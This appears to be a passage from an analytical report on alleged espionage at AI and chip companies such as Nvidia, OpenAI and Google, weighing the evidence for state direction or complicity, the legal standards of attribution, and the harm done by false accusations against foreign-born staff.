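In *Trump briefed on Jensen Huang spy claim as Nvidia's $25M gift scrutinized* (Mesa, 2026), former CIA counterintelligence analyst Peter Mattis suggested another purpose. He said that a service that targets a company's top executives is after political influence, not technical details. Even in the worst case, he did not believe that Jensen Huang was knowingly acting as an agent. If Mattis is right, the ministry would have hoped for looser export rules and lawful sales. But Chinese government restrictions have since limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would be odd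 if the ministry had worked to bring those sales about.

The suspicion at OpenAI concerns Saudi Arabia. In September 2026 the company found a recording device wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, but did not say in their complaint what he wanted the recordings for. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights or source code.

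The FBI is considering economic espionage charges against an OpenAI engineer because of concerns that he intended to offer secrets to Saudi Arabia, according to The Jerusalem Post's *FBI weighs espionage charges against OpenAI engineer over Saudi ties*. Even if he did, he may not have had orders from the Saudi government. Коммерсантъ's *WSJ* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says the FBI accepts that he may not have been acting for the Saudi authorities.

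Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said he was 90 per cent sure that Chinese spies work at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). He also said that China is capable of hacking these companies and stealing their technology. Like Aschenbrenner and Gladstone AI, he gave a reason to expect spies but didn't identify one.

MI5 was more definite in its warning about British universities. It named the China General Technology Research Institute and said its "primary purpose" was to fund research that directly improves the technical capability of China's Ministry of State Security for espionage. *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026) reports that the funded projects included covert communications and steganography, the practice of hiding information inside other messages or objects. If MI5 is right, an intelligence service organised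 the transfer, though from universities rather than AI companies. China's embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated".

### Accusations against agencies at home

No public evidence shows that an American intelligence agency took part in an illegal transfer of AI technology, or knew of one and chose to let it happen. The closest accusation is against President Trump. *‘He did nothing about it’* (2026) quotes Senator Chuck Schumer as writing that Trump had learned of Jensen Huang's affair "with a Chinese spy" more than a year earlier and "did nothing about it". People with knowledge of the intelligence told the New York Times that Trump had received at least two warnings about Alice Huang, according to Raw Story's *Trump's claim he was never warned about Nvidia spy suspect unravels* (2026). Trump says he heard of the matter "not too long ago", but also that someone could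 have mentioned it without making much impression on him. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that the Commerce Department also received a warning, and that it cleared sales of advanced chips in May.

If all of this is true, senior politicians neglected a warning about a person. It doesn't follow that they knew of a particular smuggled shipment and let it through. When Commerce licenses a sale under published rules, it is carrying out government policy, even if the policy is unwise.

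The agencies' conduct also counts against complicity. They had described Alice Huang's contacts in reports for months, and the CIA's reporting focused mainly on her role at Megaspeed and the diversion of chips. An agency that wanted the shipments to continue would have little reason to tell cabinet officials about them. AsiaOne does describe poor handling, since officials did not share the reports with Congress and the National Security Council held no cabinet-level meeting about them. Mattis offered another reason for delay: an intelligence lead takes time to become something officials can act on.

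A similar accusation about nuclear technology has better support. In 2005 Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said that the CIA had asked the Netherlands in the 1970s, when he was a minister, not to arrest Abdul Qadeer Khan, the engineer who took uranium-enrichment designs to Pakistan. According to Lubbers, the CIA wanted to keep watching Khan. Nobody in a comparable position has made such a claim about an AI company.

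### Peter Thiel's questions about Google

On 14 July 2019 the investor Peter Thiel, then on Facebook's board, told a conference in Washington that the FBI and the CIA should ask Google three questions. The first was "how many foreign intelligence agencies have infiltrated your Manhattan Project for AI?", as quoted in *Peter Thiel: FBI, CIA Must Investigate ‘Treasonous’ Google*. The second was whether Google's senior managers considered themselves "thoroughly infiltrated by Chinese intelligence". The third was whether that was why they had made the "seemingly treasonous" decision to work with the Chinese military, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Peter Thiel Calls on CIA, FBI to Investigate Google’s China Ties*.

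These questions imply that foreign spies were inside the company and that its managers knew. They do not accuse an American agency of anything.

BNN Bloomberg reports that Thiel's stated grounds were business decisions by Google: its efforts to bring its search engine back to China and its choice to let a Pentagon AI contract lapse. Google had also announced an AI research centre in China in 2017. All three have ordinary explanations. China is a huge market with many good researchers, and thousands of Google's employees had protested against the Pentagon contract. None of the three is evidence of a spy. In his last question, Thiel assumed that Google was working with the Chinese military.

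Google had already denied that in March 2019, when a spokesperson said, "We are not working with the Chinese military" (The Washington Times, 2019). That month General Joseph Dunford, then the highest-ranking American officer, had told senators that Google's work in China benefited the Chinese military at least indirectly, which is a claim about exposure. After Thiel's speech, Google called his allegations baseless and questioned his motives (Hong Kong Free Press, 2019). *The question of 'patriotism' in U.S.-China tech collaboration* (Su, 2019) reports that critics also accused Thiel of stoking trade tensions for his own business advantage. Google could reliably say which projects it had chosen to take on, but not whether it had failed to notice a spy.

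Two days after the speech, Trump tweeted that his administration would "take a look". On 24 July Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that he and the president "did diligence on this issue" and knew of no worrying work by Google with the Chinese government (Hendel, 2019, *US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin seemingly defuses Donald Trump’s ‘treason’ probe threat*). They had discussed the accusations with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Mnuchin described the company's work in China as "very minimal open-source work", according to The Daily Beast. Two days later Trump tweeted that there "may or may not be" national security concerns (The Hill, 2019, *Trump hints at investigating Google’s China work over ‘national security concerns’*).

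This check could establish what Google said it was doing in China and that two senior officials were satisfied, but not whether a spy worked at Google. Pichai could not report a spy he didn't know about, and eight days is a short time for a counterintelligence inquiry. Thiel had addressed his questions to the FBI and the CIA, but the Treasury answered them. A commentator in Newsday noted that Mnuchin was about to leave for trade talks in Beijing, which gave him a reason to avoid a quarrel.

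Google hired Linwei Ding that same year. His later theft does not bear out Thiel's suspicion, because the judge acquitted him of economic espionage.

### How much evidence an accusing government owes

Thiel was a private citizen, and nobody expected him to publish intelligence. Lawyers disagree about what a government owes when it accuses another state, and most of their work concerns cyberattacks. Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, argues that international law should require an accusing government to publish enough evidence for others to crosscheck the accusation. Other governments, companies or academics could repeat the analysis, or combine the published details with what they already know. She likens the required amount of evidence to the ordinary civil standard, under which a claim must be more likely true than false. The duty would apply only when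 a government chose to accuse a state in public.

Eichensehr thinks governments should publish evidence when they accuse other states of cyberattacks, mainly because officials who know that outsiders will check their work are likely to reason more carefully, and because accusations without evidence can raise tensions between states. She also thinks domestic law is too weak a check. American prosecutors need only probable cause for an indictment, and when the accused hackers stay abroad, no court tests the evidence. Her model for publishing evidence is a report in which the security company Mandiant identified hackers in China's army and included technical details that others could use. In *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, she adds that companies and other private bodies often attribute attacks faster and in more detail than governments do.

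The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have resisted such a rule and treat public attribution as a political decision. Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said in 2018 that no law obliges a state to publish the information behind an attribution. Their main practical argument is that publishing evidence exposes its source. In 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures and said it was withholding some evidence to protect sources and methods. Many security experts doubted the accusation. The New York Times later reported that the NSA had already broken into North Korean networks, and publishing what it saw there would have shown North Korea where to look for the intrusion.

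Governments can sometimes publish technical details without exposing their best source, but those details may not convince anyone. American agencies released malware samples after the Democratic Party was hacked in 2016, but *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* (Banks, 2017) found little forensic evidence in the agencies' report to confirm that Russia was responsible.

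Crosschecking is even harder for many transfers of AI technology. Several companies may see the malware and network addresses that a hacking group leaves behind, but outsiders have nothing to analyse when an intelligence officer recruits an engineer in person. Eichensehr's standard would therefore suit a break-in at an AI company much better than a case like Alice Huang's, where the agencies could publish little except the intelligence itself.

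### When a private act counts as a state's

International law has its own test for attributing private people's actions to a state. It comes from articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under Article 8, a private person's conduct counts as the state's if the person acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. Mačák argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate standards, so meeting any one is enough.

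A state gives instructions when it tells someone to do a particular job. Direction suggests that the state guides the work as it goes on. Control is the most disputed of the three terms. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States. Attribution would have required effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test of overall control in 1999, but the International Court of Justice declined to adopt that test for state responsibility in 2007.

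The table applies these rules to someone who copies an AI company's files.

| What investigators can prove | Does the copying count as the state's act? |
|---|---|
| An intelligence officer copied the files personally | Yes, because the officer is part of the state |
| An officer told a private engineer to copy them | Yes, under "instructions" |
| A ministry supervised a company's copying campaign | Probably, under "direction" or "control" |
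| The state funds the company or owns shares in it | Not for that reason alone |
| Officials knew and did nothing | Not under Article 8 |
| A ministry later used the product | Only if the state adopts the copying as its own |

Even if the American agencies' claim that distillation was "likely with Chinese government awareness" is true, that awareness would not make the six firms' conduct an act of the Chinese state. Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law would not do so either, because a general duty to assist intelligence work is not an instruction to copy anything in particular. If the copying did count as an act of the state, it would be unlawful under international law only if it broke an international obligation, and states disagree about whether spying does.

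### Weak security and foreign-born staff

Accusers often cite a company's weak security and its foreign-born staff as signs of complicity. The value of these facts as evidence depends on how much more common they are in cases of complicity than in cases of ordinary negligence. Suppose 1,000 companies have each lost a model's weights. In 50 cases (5 per cent), an agency at home knew and let it happen, and in the other 950 the cause was negligence. If 80 per cent of each group had weak security, 40 of the 800 companies with weak security were complicity cases. That is still 5 per cent, so in this example, learning that a company had weak security does not make complicity more likely.

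The same goes for foreign-born staff. Almost every AI company employs them, so they would be present in nearly all 1,000 cases. Even with both facts together, the probability is still 5 per cent.

Suppose an internal order to stop watching the thief turns up in 40 per cent of the complicity cases and 4 per cent of the others, since agencies also drop cases for lack of staff. The order would then turn up in 20 of the 50 complicity cases and 38 of the other 950. Finding one raises the chance of complicity from 5 per cent to 20 in 58, or about 34 per cent. The order is ten times as likely under complicity, but negligence is still the more likely explanation. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the chance to about 84 per cent, but two newspaper stories that rely on the same official are not independent.

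### What would count as evidence

| Evidence | That a foreign service ran the transfer | That an agency at home allowed it | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasking messages | An officer asks for specific files before anyone copies them | A supervisor orders agents to leave a known thief alone | Forgery, or a date after the copying |
| Payments | Money from the service reaches the thief around the time of the copying | The agency pays an informant it knows to be moving the files | An ordinary salary or investment can look similar |
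| A handler's testimony | The officer who recruited the thief describes the task | The informant's case officer describes the decision | The witness may want leniency |
| A defector's records | The service's files list the source and what arrived | The files mention help from the agency | A defector may exaggerate |
| Intercepts, released or tested in court | Officers discuss the theft while it is under way | A log shows that the agency heard the plan in time to stop it | Selective quotation or poor translation |

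In 2021 an American jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of economic espionage offences in a case about jet engines. The evidence included his messages to an engineer at GE Aviation who was by then cooperating with the FBI. The FBI let the contact continue so that Belgian police could arrest Xu. An agency can know of an attempted theft and let it run for a while in order to stop it. To prove complicity, investigators would also have to show that the agency meant to allow the technology to be transferred.

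Some findings are evidence against the claim that an intelligence agency directed or allowed a transfer. If investigators search a suspect's devices and accounts and find no contact with a foreign intelligence service, it is less likely that one directed the suspect, though a careful spy might have left no trace there. The FBI's assessment of Alice Huang is evidence that she was not an agent, because the bureau has seen intelligence that the public has not. An agency is less likely to have wanted a transfer to succeed if it opened an inquiry, warned the company or stopped a shipment.

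### The harm done by false accusations

Anming Hu, a researcher in Tennessee, lost his job and his laboratory before any court had heard the fraud case against him. *The US Government Has a Track Record of Falsely Accusing People* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that FBI agents followed him for nearly two years without finding anything to support the charges. A judge acquitted him in 2021, and his university took him back in 2022.

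Suspicion also spreads from one person to a whole group. Days after the FBI arrested Alfozan, Sexton's commentary *How Many Foreign Workers at US AI Firms Are Spies?* (2026) used that one arrest to raise a question about everyone in the industry with a foreign passport. Prosecutors had not charged Alfozan with espionage, and the government had not said whether he was acting for anyone else, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). Engineers who expect their colleagues to suspect them have a reason not to tell the security team when a stranger from their home country offers money for information, even though the team needs to know about such offers.
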